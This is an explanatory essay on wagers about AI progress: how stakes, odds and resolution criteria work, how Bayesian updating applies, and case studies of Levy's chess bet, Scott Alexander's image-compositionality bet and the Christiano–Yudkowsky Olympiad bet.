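# Betting on Theories of AI Progress: How Wagers Are Settled and What They Show

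## What a bet can show about a theory

People who disagree about artificial intelligence sometimes bet on it. They pick an event that outsiders can check, such as a program reaching a certain score on an exam by a given date, and whoever predicted wrongly pays. AI researchers have made such bets publicly since at least 1968, when the subject was chess. The bettors usually care more about the underlying disagreement than the money. In 2022, for example, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader that image generators would soon draw complicated scenes correctly. They disagreed about whether larger programs of the same kind would be enough.

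A theory here is a general account of why AI succeeds or fails. One popular theory is that scale is enough, meaning that the remaining weaknesses of AI models will go away if they are made larger and trained on more data with more computing power. A rival theory is that a new design is needed because present models lack something that scale alone will never supply. Nobody can bet on either theory directly, because there is no particular date on which "scale is enough" comes true and nobody certifies that it has. Bettors instead choose an observable outcome, such as a score reached by a deadline, to stand in for the theory.

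How well a bet's target score tests the theory behind it varies greatly. A program can reach the score by a method neither bettor had considered. It can also miss the score for reasons unrelated to how AI works, for instance because the company that planned to build it ran out of money.

### The terms of a bet

The stakes are what each side pays if it loses, and the odds are the ratio between them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of current AI, has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at the AI company OpenAI. If AI can perform at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can perform fewer, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, so the odds are ten to one.

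Any odds have a break-even probability, at which a bettor neither gains nor loses on average. Brundage stands to win $2,000 with probability p and to lose $20,000 with probability 1 − p, so he breaks even when p is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. In general, somebody who risks A to win B breaks even at A/(A + B). Brundage should take the bet only if he thinks success is at least 91% likely. Marcus should take it if he thinks success is any less likely than that, so even a person who put it at 85% could accept his side. An onlooker can therefore infer a minimum for Brundage's confidence from the odds, but almost nothing about Marcus's. Marcus's announcement of the bet includes a warning not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

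The resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding who has won. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025), a question on a public forecasting site, concerned a contest on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that were then far harder for programs than for people. Its criteria specified which leaderboard column would count, set a closing date and covered the disqualification of an entry. A judge applies the criteria, and may be a panel, as in the bet between Marcus and Brundage, or one of the bettors.

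Contamination is a particular worry with AI. If two people bet on whether a model will pass an exam, and its training data included a website with the answers, the model may pass from memory. Tests of AI forecasters on past events have a similar problem, because information about what happened can leak into the test. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such tests, notes that many of the researchers admit to leakage, and it does not accept the results as proof that any program equals the best human forecasters.

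If an AI system passes an exam by recalling answers it saw in training, the result may well satisfy the wording of a bet without testing the disagreement that the bettors meant to settle. Even a conscientious judge can do little about this afterwards unless the bettors included a clause about such contamination.

### From the outcome to the theory

Suppose that a bet has paid out. How much should a bystander's view of the two theories change? Bayesians, who hold that beliefs come in degrees and should follow the rules of probability, answer with Bayes' rule. Let S be "scale is enough", D "a new design is needed" and O the outcome. P(S) is the probability of S beforehand, P(S | O) is its probability once O has happened, and P(O | S) is the probability of O if S is true. The version for two rival hypotheses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) then comes to this:

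P(S | O) / P(D | O) = [P(S) / P(D)] × [P(O | S) / P(O | D)]

The new odds between the theories equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcome under one theory divided by its probability under the other. The formula does not include the size of the stakes or how impressive the outcome looked.

A bystander might start by giving a 50% chance to each of two theories, "scale is enough" and "a new design is needed". If success has a 70% chance under the first theory and a 30% chance under the second, the likelihood ratio is 7 to 3, and a success raises the bystander's probability for "scale is enough" to 70%. If success instead has a 60% chance under the second theory, the ratio is 7 to 6, and a success raises that probability only to 7/13, or about 54%.

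| Chance of success if scale is enough | Chance of success if a new design is needed | Belief in "scale is enough" after a success | Belief in "scale is enough" after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| 70% | 60% | 54% | 43% |

A $100 bet at even odds pays $100 in both rows. In the lower row, the bystander would learn more from a failure than from a success, because success was likely under both theories and only a failure would be very surprising.

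Bettors who thought in these terms would notice the difference when negotiating odds. With chances of 70% and 30%, even odds suit both of them, and each expects to gain $40 on average from a $100 bet. With 70% and 60%, the believer in a new design also thinks success is more likely than not, so he or she should refuse to bet against it at even odds. The two could still agree on a break-even probability of 65%, with the believer in scale risking $65 to win $35, but each would then expect to gain only $5. A bet that both sides are eager to take is therefore some evidence, though not very strong, that their theories really differ about the outcome.

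Evidence can be measured in bits. An outcome that one theory made twice as probable as its rival did supplies one bit, which doubles the odds in that theory's favor. Bits from independent outcomes add up. In the worked example in Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, five independent doublings raise even odds to 32 to 1, or about 97%. A success in the upper row of the table supplies about 1.2 bits, and one in the lower row about 0.2. Starting from even odds, four independent upper-row successes would bring the odds to roughly 30 to 1. Reaching the same odds would take twenty-two independent lower-row successes. Successes in AI are seldom independent, however, because most depend on the same few companies and the same growth in computing power.

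The same arithmetic applies to forecasts with no money on them. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a survey in which the median forecast was mostly right about a year's progress on five benchmarks (standard tests) of AI research skill. Epoch AI describes the typical participant as a junior AI professional who expects human-level machine intelligence by 2040. The accuracy of the one-year forecasts supports the 2040 forecast only to the extent that people who don't expect human-level machine intelligence by then would have predicted different scores, and many of them could have extended the same trend lines by twelve months.

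The percentages in the example are invented, and a real theory does not include any. To get one, a bettor has to add auxiliary assumptions, which are further claims such as how much a company will spend on its next model. The 70% for "scale is enough" might combine a 75% chance that the company pays for a model ten times larger, a 90% chance of success if it does, and a 10% chance of success if it does not (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7). Suppose the company cuts its budget, builds no larger model and misses the score. The believer in scale loses the bet. But if success without a larger model was also 10% likely under the rival theory, the likelihood ratio is exactly one once the budget cut is known, so the loss is evidence about the company's finances and does not favor either theory.

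This way of reasoning raises deeper worries, including whether a broad theory can have a probability at all. But even if we accept it, we still need to ask three questions about any finished bet: whether the judge followed the letter of the bet, whether the outcome matched its spirit, and how much the outcome should change our belief in the theories. The answers can differ, as they did in the first famous bet about AI.

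### David Levy's chess bet

In August 1968 John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and one of the leading figures in AI, lost a game of chess to David Levy, the reigning Scottish champion. They were at a party for conference guests given by Donald Michie, who ran the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception at Edinburgh University. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), McCarthy said a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, and Michie took half of McCarthy's side of the bet.

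Levy was then earning £895 a year. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he recalls how the bet grew. Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted to bet on five years. Levy told Papert that this would be unfair to him and let him bet £250 on the original ten-year terms. Ed Kozdrowicki, a chess programmer, added another £250. Around 1974 Michie doubled his own share to £500, which brought the total to £1,250, and made a side bet that if Levy lost, it would be to a program Michie had helped to develop. The side bet was more interesting as a test of a theory, because Michie could win it only if his own ideas about chess programming worked.

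The original parties shook hands on a deadline of the end of August 1978 but never wrote anything down, which left the meaning of "beat" open. Some rules existed by the spring of 1977, when Michie arranged a match in Pittsburgh between Levy and Chess 4.5, a program from Northwestern University. *Chess match* (1977), a Carnegie-Mellon University press release, says that Levy could have a rematch if he lost or tied, but the computer could not have one in that session if he won. The program was rated 2070 and Levy 2375. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion who worked at Carnegie-Mellon, put the computer's chances at about one in ten. Levy won the first of two planned games and did not need to play the second.

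The deciding match began in Toronto on 26 August 1978, against the improved Chess 4.7. Levy knew that the program could look only a limited number of moves ahead, so he made quiet moves whose purpose would appear much later. He overdid this in the first game and barely managed a draw, then won the next two. With a comfortable lead, he tried a sharp, risky game to see what would happen, and lost badly. He returned to his quiet style for the fifth game and won the match by 3½ to 1½. The Chessprogramming wiki's game-by-game results give the same score.

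If the bet was on a match, Levy won it, but McCarthy's words at the party are less clear. A program "that could beat" Levy might mean one that could win a single game against him, and Chess 4.7 did. The match also ran into September, past the agreed deadline. McCarthy, Michie and Papert did not press either point. All three paid promptly, according to a February 1979 letter from Levy reprinted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy*. Kozdrowicki did not pay, and the handshake that was enough for people who trusted one another gave Levy no way to make him pay.

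McCarthy sent a letter with his cheque. By Levy's account, it said that he did not mind losing, because he had expected Levy to be beaten by an intelligent program, and progress had instead come from brute force, with programs examining enormous numbers of positions in a fairly stupid way. This explanation deserves some suspicion because McCarthy had just lost the bet, but he kept to it. *John McCarthy and computer chess* (mclure, 1981) describes a dinner at which he complained that programmers were putting less and less AI into their programs. In a draft paper, McCarthy (1989) observed that the chess machine Deep Thought had beaten its first grandmaster using millions of times as much computation as the grandmaster did. By then machines were winning, and he could easily have claimed vindication. If Chess 4.7 had won in Toronto, McCarthy would have won the bet through a method that he did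 not regard as a success for his science.

Levy's victory in Toronto in 1978 counted against the prediction that a computer would beat him within ten years, but it should hardly have moved anyone who expected strong chess machines later. A person who expected them in the 1990s would also have expected Levy to win in 1978. Berliner's estimate for the Pittsburgh match shows how small the effect of a Levy win could be. He gave Levy a 90% chance of winning, so after a Levy win even a theory that gave the computer no chance would gain on his view by a factor of only 10 to 9. A bystander who began at even odds between the two would move to about 53% in favor of that theory.

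Levy became more confident in computer chess even though he won his bet against it. In 1973 he had written that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. In a 1979 interview with *Omni*, reprinted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, he was certain that a computer would one day be a "terrifyingly good" world champion. His argument relied on the auxiliary assumption that computers would become a hundred thousand or a million times faster within about a decade. He had also watched the programs improve for years, and had seen one nearly win the first game in Toronto and win the fourth. The payout reflected none of this, because a bet on who wins a match pays the same amount however close the match is.

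Levy won one more bet, for $1,000 over five years, by beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984. That year, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player. Deep Thought beat Levy 4–0 in 1989, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

### The AI Bookie

Fifty years after Michie's party, Bollacker, Paritosh and Welty (2018) tried to make betting an ordinary part of AI research. *Place Your Bets* introduced their column, "The AI Bookie", in *AI Magazine*, a journal of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They wanted predictions that a judge could unambiguously mark right or wrong when they came due. They discouraged bets that were too general to evaluate or too specific to one institution or person.

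In *Betting on bets* (2021), the editors Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker reported "universal approval" of scientific betting among their colleagues, but "nearly universal silence" when they asked for actual bets. In three years they had obtained three full bets, on voice interfaces, on autonomous weapons and on whether machine learning would stop needing hand-labelled data. They got all three by what they call in-person arm twisting, and one of the editors was a party to the bet on voice interfaces. They had also offered readers ten predictions by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz to bet against, but nobody took one up.

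They suggest several reasons. One side of every bet ends up publicly wrong, an unusual risk in a field that publishes almost only successes. A bet also takes months to write and earns less prestige than a paper. Finally, scientists learn to look for experiments that will support a hypothesis, but get no training in finding exactly where they disagree with a colleague. This last reason is probably the most important for bets on theories, because two people can argue for years about whether scale is enough without finding an event they could realistically observe and to which they would give clearly different probabilities.

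In the bet on labelling, for example, the bettors could not say precisely what counted as human labelling, such as whether a blood-pressure reading counts if a nurse types it in. They decided to count papers instead. Each year they would draw sixty at random from each of three major conferences and record whether each paper used human-labelled data. If the share that did fell by a statistically significant amount between 2020 and 2025, those who expected machines to outgrow labels would win. Otherwise their opponents would. This rule is clear, but it doesn't directly test whether machines have outgrown labels. Researchers might use fewer labels because labelling is tedious or because the fashionable problems had changed. A real decline that was too small to be statistically significant would also count as a win for the side that predicted an increase. The column's editors were to settle disagreements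 over individual papers, although one of them, Praveen Paritosh, was betting against the decline.

Welty and colleagues nonetheless thought the effort worthwhile, because writing out a bet often changed the disagreement, and in the end the positions of the people involved, years before any result was due. The column seems to have stopped with "Betting on Bets", which was still the newest entry in its index at Interactive AI Magazine in July 2026. The index listed no result for the bet on labelling.

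## The bet on complex image prompts

In 2022, OpenAI's new image generator DALL-E 2 could draw a woman, a raven and a key, but it often combined them wrongly. Scott Alexander ran into this while designing stained-glass windows. He asked for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. The results included a library with a stained-glass window and a creature that was half human and half raven. DALL-E 2 lacked what researchers call compositionality, the ability to work out a phrase's meaning from its parts and their arrangement, so that "astronaut rides horse" and "horse rides astronaut" lead to different pictures.

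Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of these errors, and he expected them to go away within a few months of further research. A commenter named Vitor called this naive. In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander quotes Vitor as attributing the failures to the lack of "an actual internal world model", meaning a representation of things and how they relate. Truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete" to Vitor, or about as hard as building a machine with general intelligence.

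Alexander was relying on the track record of OpenAI's GPT language models. Gary Marcus had published lists of questions the models got wrong, and later versions answered most of them correctly. In a reply that Alexander quotes in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus granted that the chance of a right answer on any given example had gone up, but he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. Three years later the two men had nearly the same argument about the result of the bet.

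### The terms

Vitor offered to bet and asked for ideas about how to make the question testable. Alexander proposed the terms, which Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, reprints. On June 1, 2025, they would take the best image generator then available, with Alexander deciding which one that was, and ask it for five scenes:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
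- a man in a factory looking at a cat that wears a top hat, in oils
- a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail, as digital art
- an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick, as a 3D render
- a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, as pixel art

The program would draw ten images of each scene. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five scenes, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail. The loser would pay $100. If the bettors disagreed about the images, Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, would decide.

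Gwern was not neutral about the theories, and his view was close to Alexander's guess. Gwern argued that DALL-E 2's problems all looked solvable with known techniques, partly because the program had learned language from short image captions and a full language model would do much better. Vitor accepted the arrangement anyway. He never expected the bet to settle the question scientifically, and saw it as a way to state an intuition so that it could turn out false and nobody could quietly revise it later.

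### Three years of grading

DALL-E 2 drew none of the five scenes correctly in June 2022. In September, Alexander announced that he had already won. He had persuaded a Google employee to run the prompts through two unreleased programs, Imagen and Parti, and he judged that Imagen got three scenes right and Parti two. Parti drew a third scene correctly on its eleventh image, but only the first ten counted.

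Imagen would not draw people, so Alexander replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. He accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer, reasoning that the program would have drawn a proper farmer if he could have asked for one.

Many readers thought the claim was premature. Edwin Chen, whose company Surge AI employs people to rate AI output, had ten raters examine the pictures. Surge AI reported that only the cat clearly passed, with nine of the ten accepting its best picture. The raters split five to five on the best llama, because some saw a globe on the animal's rump where Alexander saw a bell on its tail, and others suspected that the robot was holding the object. The raven had no key in its mouth. Nobody recognized a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked more orange than red.

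Surge AI also showed people the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody guessed that the llama had a bell on its tail, and the supposed key in the raven scene looked to them like a cane, an umbrella or a donut. This was a useful check because people who know there should be a key will look for one. In a third test, twenty raters compared Imagen directly with DALL-E 2 and preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two. So it was not clear that Imagen, which Alexander had scored at three out of five, was much better than DALL-E 2, which he had scored at zero.

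In *Open Thread 245*, Alexander withdrew the claim and apologized to "Vitor and others". He had not asked Vitor about the robots, the announcement or the retraction. Vitor later described waking up to hundreds of comments about a bet that was apparently over, and said he had never agreed to the robots. Following the written terms could have prevented most of this, since they set a test for June 2025, named a judge for disagreements, and gave neither bettor the right to declare victory early.

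People soon began betting on Chen's verdict itself. Metaculus' *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest* (2022), which the forecasting site ran with Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, had fifty questions. One asked whether an image model would win the bet during 2023 to Chen's satisfaction. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) records 85 forecasters and a community forecast of 90%. Alexander mentions a 62% figure from prediction markets.

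In January 2024, *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) reported that two newer programs had also failed to meet the bet's terms. Five raters judged ten images per prompt from each program. Midjourney failed on all fifty of its images. DALL-E 3 passed on the cat and the farmer, which left it one scene short of winning. It never put the bell on the llama's tail or the key in the raven's mouth.

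The astronaut scene came closest. In one image the fox wore red lipstick but floated beside the astronaut. In another the astronaut held the fox, but people who had not seen the prompt thought the red thing at its mouth was a cherry or a tongue. The two images together contained every element of the scene, but neither combined them all, which was the weakness the bet was about.

Some market users were furious, and one of them called Chen an asshole. But they had needed to predict both what the programs could draw and how strictly Chen would grade, and his strictness was public before the question opened. Anyone who had read about the llama in 2022 knew that a bell in roughly the right place might not count. The forecasters may have judged the technology about right and still lost, since a slightly more lenient reading of "holding" or "wearing lipstick" would have reversed the result.

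By December 2024, Alexander thought Google's Imagen 3 had reached three out of five. He could not reach Chen to confirm it, so he let the bet run to its deadline. On June 1, 2025, a reader ran the prompts through ChatGPT 4o, and Alexander scored it five out of five. Gwern agreed that he had clearly won.

| Scene | Imagen, September 2022 (Surge AI's raters) | DALL-E 3, January 2024 (Surge AI's raters) | Imagen 3, December 2024 (Alexander) | ChatGPT 4o, June 2025 (Alexander, with Gwern agreeing) |
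|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven with key | Fail | Fail (0 of 10 images) | Fail | Pass |
| Cat in top hat | Pass | Pass (9 of 10) | Pass | Pass |
| Llama with bell | Fail (raters split 5–5) | Fail (0 of 10) | Pass | Pass |
| Fox in lipstick | Fail | Fail (0 of 10) | Fail | Pass |
| Farmer with red ball | Fail | Pass (2 of 10) | Pass | Pass |
| Scenes passed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The ball still looked rather orange. Gwern accepted it as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, and people correct for the color of the light when judging an object's color. Some readers also complained that the stained glass looked like a drawing of stained glass. Even if a judge had rejected both pictures, Alexander would still have had three correct scenes, enough to win the $100. Vitor conceded in a comment on the announcement.

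### Ten tries at each prompt

The rule that one good image in ten was enough helped Alexander a great deal. Suppose that a program draws any of the scenes correctly one time in ten, and that its attempts are independent. The chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the program passes a given prompt about 65% of the time. Its chance of passing at least three prompts out of five is then

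10 × 0.651³ × 0.349² + 5 × 0.651⁴ × 0.349 + 0.651⁵ ≈ 0.77

A program that got only one picture in ten right would therefore win the bet about 77% of the time. With only one image per prompt, it would win less than 1% of the time. Under the ten-image rule, a program that was right one time in fifteen would still win about half the time. Vitor realized soon after making the bet that counting only the best image made the task too easy, but he didn't try to pull out.

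The rule was one of Marcus's complaints about the first victory claim. Marcus (2022) pointed out in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?* that no school pupil gets ten tries at every exam question. He also objected that Alexander had tested several programs and announced the best result. The arithmetic supports him here too. A program that is right one time in twenty wins the bet about 32% of the time, but if four such programs are tested independently, the chance that at least one wins is about 79%. Alexander had reported scores for four programs in September 2022. The terms let him choose the program, but it was supposed to be the best one available, and he could not know which that was until he had seen the pictures.

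Marcus wanted a larger test and gave Winoground as an example. In Winoground, a model has to match two images with two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". He reported that people scored about 90% on it and that none of the models tested did much better than chance. In *Open Thread 242*, Alexander accepted that five examples could not make anyone very sure. He still held the weaker claim that Imagen's pictures were "some evidence" that scaling and normal progress would be enough, though Surge AI's grading later removed most of that evidence.

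The calculation assumes that all five scenes are equally hard for a program, but they weren't for DALL-E 3. In Chen's grading, 11 of its 50 images were correct, a rate of 22%. If every image had had that same chance of being correct, whatever the prompt, DALL-E 3 would have won more than 99% of the time. It lost because nine of the eleven correct images were of the cat scene. The ten-image rule required little reliability, but the requirement of three different scenes did test breadth, and it kept DALL-E 3 from winning with one scene that it happened to draw well.

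According to Alexander, ChatGPT 4o produced all five winning pictures on the first try, so it did not need the leniency. A program that was right one time in ten would do this once in 100,000 attempts, and a program would have to be right about 87% of the time to have an even chance of it. Alexander would have collected the same $100 if each of three scenes had come out right once in ten tries, so the pictures are much better evidence of what image models can do than the payout is.

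Alexander also made an error that the payout doesn't reflect. In June 2022 he expected these problems to last a few months, but they lasted between two and a half and three years, depending on whether one accepts his own grading of Imagen 3. Vitor said in his concession that he had been too pessimistic, though "not by a lot", and that he would have won a two-year bet. Surge AI's grading of DALL-E 3, five months before a two-year deadline, makes this plausible. Neither man's theory contained a date, and the winner probably depended on their choice of three years rather than two.

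### The argument over mastery

Alexander began his announcement by saying that he had bet on AI "mastering" image compositionality. The bet's terms did not use that word, and in 2022 he had said that he was not claiming mastery for Imagen. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed that Alexander had won and that the programs had improved, but denied that success on five prompts showed any general ability. Chen, who had been confident that some program would win by 2025, had already asked in his 2024 grading how well the bet measured image understanding, since its prompts were not very detailed.

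In one of his counterexamples, Marcus asked 4o for five characters in a row on a stage: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a bear with three heads, a child holding a donkey, and a doctor holding a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times running. On the first try, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel. 4o also misdescribed its mistakes in the picture. Marcus said he found half a dozen clear failures of this kind in less than an hour, many of them involving the parts of things.

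He also raised the possibility of contamination, since the five prompts had been public for three years and a developer can train on any known prompt or make extra training examples to fix a known weakness. Alexander replied in *Open Thread 390* that 4o did just as well on other prompts of similar difficulty. In the comments on his announcement, a reader who suspected contamination had proposed a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit wearing eyeshadow, and found the resulting picture convincing. Marcus himself reported that 4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top.

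Alexander has the stronger argument on this point. Marcus argued that 4o did well on prompts people had discussed and worse on new ones, but the prompts it failed were also harder. The stage scene has five figures, each unusual in some way, while each scene in the bet has one or two oddities. If memory explained the success, 4o should have failed on new prompts that were as easy as the old ones, and it apparently didn't.

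This does not answer Marcus's main objection, which is that drawing foxes in lipstick and rabbits in eyeshadow falls well short of drawing whatever somebody describes. Alexander found a failure of his own. He asked 4o for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper whose headline announced that he had won his bet, and with a raven on its shoulder holding a key. The program could not get it quite right, and the raven ended up perched well away from anything that looked like the fox's shoulder. Alexander called this the "one discordant note" in his story, because he thought that a smart person could follow an arbitrarily complicated prompt. (Several of his readers doubted that.)

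He explained the program's failures by comparing it to a person who hears a long request once and has to draw it from memory. People do badly at this too, and nobody concludes that they don't understand the words. He also made an analogy to arithmetic, saying that AI models and people both tend to manage two-digit multiplication in their heads and fail at three digits. He admitted that he could not prove his explanation. In his view, there is no fundamental difference between matching patterns and understanding. Programs move from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and when the patterns are as deep as those humans can match, we call the result real understanding. He pointed out that people kept naming things AI would never do without real understanding, and that AI kept doing them with better pattern-matching.

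Both theories, however, can explain either result. If a program succeeds, Alexander can say that it has learned deeper patterns, and Vitor can say that training has finally given it something like a world model. Vitor said that success would require such a model, but he never said that training could not supply it. If a program fails on a longer prompt, Marcus can say that it never had the general ability, and Alexander can say that it ran out of working memory. Alexander expected the remaining failures to end once programs could draw part of a picture, check it against the prompt and then continue. He allowed that engineers might have to add the necessary skills by hand. Someone who believes that progress requires new designs could accept most of that forecast.

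It is also unclear whether scale won the bet. Readers of the announcement pointed out that 4o was believed to generate images differently from its predecessors. Older programs started from random noise and gradually turned it into a picture, guided by a separate language component. The newer one was thought to handle language and pictures together, producing images piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. If the readers were right, the success is evidence against Vitor's expectation that the problem would last, but it gives much less support to the claim that larger versions of the same program would be enough. It fits Alexander's original guess about a better language model rather well.

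Marcus ended his reply by offering Alexander another bet. He predicted that limitations inherent in large language models would still make counterexamples like his easy to find at the end of 2027, when his bet with Miles Brundage also comes due. In his open thread response, Alexander discussed contamination and did not take up the offer.

Marcus's offer would be hard to judge as worded, because it does not specify how many prompts a person may try, how complicated they may be or how often the program must fail. A person who tries sixty prompts on a program that is right 90% of the time should expect six failures, the number Marcus found in 4o. Even his four failures on the stage scene are inconclusive. A program that could draw it one time in ten would fail four times in a row about 66% of the time, yet it would pass about 65% of the time under the rule that Alexander and Vitor used. A mediocre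 program could satisfy either Alexander's rule, which depended on finding a success, or Marcus's, which depends on finding a failure.

One of Alexander's readers suggested a better design. The bettors would agree on ten prompts of equal complexity and have a computer pick five at random to publish, so everyone could follow the models' progress. Only Gwern would keep the other five, which would decide the bet.

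## The bet on Olympiad gold

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known researchers on the dangers of advanced AI, disagreed about how suddenly AI would become powerful. Christiano expected a smooth "takeoff", in which AI would improve steadily and change the economy for years before any system was strong enough to threaten humanity. Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff was more likely, in which AI would go from modest to overwhelming abilities too quickly for anyone to adjust.

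Yudkowsky and Christiano argued largely from history. Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky contra Christiano on AI takeoff speeds*, recounts that Yudkowsky compared AI to the nuclear bomb, a sudden leap in what people could do, while Christiano relied on the long record of gradual growth in technology and the economy. They disagreed even about recent cases. In a published conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano complains that Yudkowsky overestimates how big a jump came with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A future event would make a better test, but according to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a guide to these debates, the participants tended to talk past each other and struggled to find predictions on which their worldviews differed.

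The bet concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for high-school students. According to Epoch AI (2025), contestants solve three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day, and must write full proofs. Each problem is worth seven points, for a total of 42, and roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold. The problems are new every year, so an AI is less likely to have seen them in training, and experienced graders already know how to mark the proofs. Researchers had also set an IMO Grand Challenge to build an AI that could win gold.

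In November 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus gave the Grand Challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025. Yudkowsky thought this was too low and doubled it to "at least 16%". Christiano, who had been at the 2008 Olympiad, started at 4%. He then considered how a very impressive theorem-proving program would have done in ten recent contests, and judged that it could plausibly have won gold in two and might just have managed it in four more. He had underestimated how often solving four of the six problems was enough for gold. He raised his forecast to 8% and kept 4% for a harder feat, solving the hardest problem of any contest from 2022 to 2025.

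Christiano recorded these forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022, after OpenAI announced that a program had solved some olympiad problems. He said a silver or bronze medal would not count for either side, since he was not confident that AI would miss those. He and Yudkowsky had also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but did not find a clean disagreement. The bet involved no money.

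### One bit against an eighth of a bit

Christiano measured the stakes in "epistemic credit", the amount by which an observer should shift trust from one forecaster to the other. The calculation is the likelihood ratio again, with two forecasters in place of two theories. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so gold would be worth

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

to Yudkowsky. If no AI won gold, Christiano would have given the actual outcome a 92% chance and Yudkowsky 84%, so Christiano would earn

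log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits,

or about an eighth of a bit. An observer who had trusted them equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal, and Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky otherwise.

Yudkowsky could therefore win the bet on an event that he himself thought had an 84% chance of not happening. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than one bit of credit if gold came, and encouraged him to state a higher number in advance. That would have cost Yudkowsky more if he was wrong:

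| Yudkowsky's forecast for gold | His gain if an AI wins gold | His loss if none does |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1.0 bits | 0.13 bits |
| 30% | 1.9 bits | 0.39 bits |
| 50% | 2.6 bits | 0.88 bits |

He stayed at 16%.

A reader of the post worked out an equivalent bet in play money. Each man starts with 1,000 units, of which Christiano risks 333 and Yudkowsky risks 37. If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky ends up with 1,333 units and Christiano with 667, the 2-to-1 ratio that one bit implies. These stakes break even if the probability of gold is 10%. If the men used 12%, halfway between their forecasts, Yudkowsky would risk about 45 units. Without a gold medal, Christiano would then end up with 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky, which matches Christiano's own calculation.

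Neither man could expect to learn much from this bet. By his own numbers, Yudkowsky stood to gain 0.05 bits on average (0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13), and by Christiano's numbers, Christiano stood to gain 0.04. They would have needed twenty or more such independent bets before either could expect to gain a full bit. Christiano said a bigger portfolio of bets would have been better, but that he would take what he could get.

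Another reader objected that even one bit was far too much. This reader would multiply the odds by about 1.05 if Yudkowsky won and 1.005 if Christiano did, and would update more on a gold in 2022 than on one in 2025. Starting from equal trust, a factor of 1.05 raises Yudkowsky's share from 50% to about 51%, whereas a factor of two raises it to 67%. Christiano basically agreed, and moved his remark about doubling Yudkowsky's weight into a footnote. He said that observers had other evidence about the two men, which was not independent of this bet. He also said that the bet compared a few hours of thought by each of them, whereas people wanted to compare their models of AI.

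I would add nothing to the second of these reasons except the other people in the comments, some of whom beat both bettors.

One of them put the chance of gold at 30%, which by the same scoring is 0.9 bits better than Yudkowsky's forecast and 1.9 bits better than Christiano's. Another thought most people in deep learning would put it above 16%. This made Christiano uneasy, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual view. A gold medal would favor Yudkowsky over Christiano, but it could not favor Yudkowsky's theory over those of the many people who expected gold for other reasons.

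### The update Christiano announced in advance

Alexander and Marcus could each explain any picture after seeing it. Christiano made it harder for himself to do the same with the Olympiad result by writing down beforehand what he would conclude. If an AI won gold, he might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake the world) by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

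Together with his 8% forecast, the first pair of numbers determines how likely he must have thought gold was under each theory:

P(gold | hard takeoff) = 0.5 × 0.08 / 0.3 ≈ 13%

P(gold | no hard takeoff) = 0.5 × 0.08 / 0.7 ≈ 6%

It also determines what he should have believed if the deadline passed without a gold medal:

P(hard takeoff | no gold) = 0.3 × (1 − 0.133) / 0.92 ≈ 28%

He saw a 92% chance that his estimate would fall by less than two points and an 8% chance that it would rise by twenty. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel out, as they must for anyone who follows Bayes' rule. The same calculation for transformative AI by 2040 gives a probability of about 24% if no AI wins gold.

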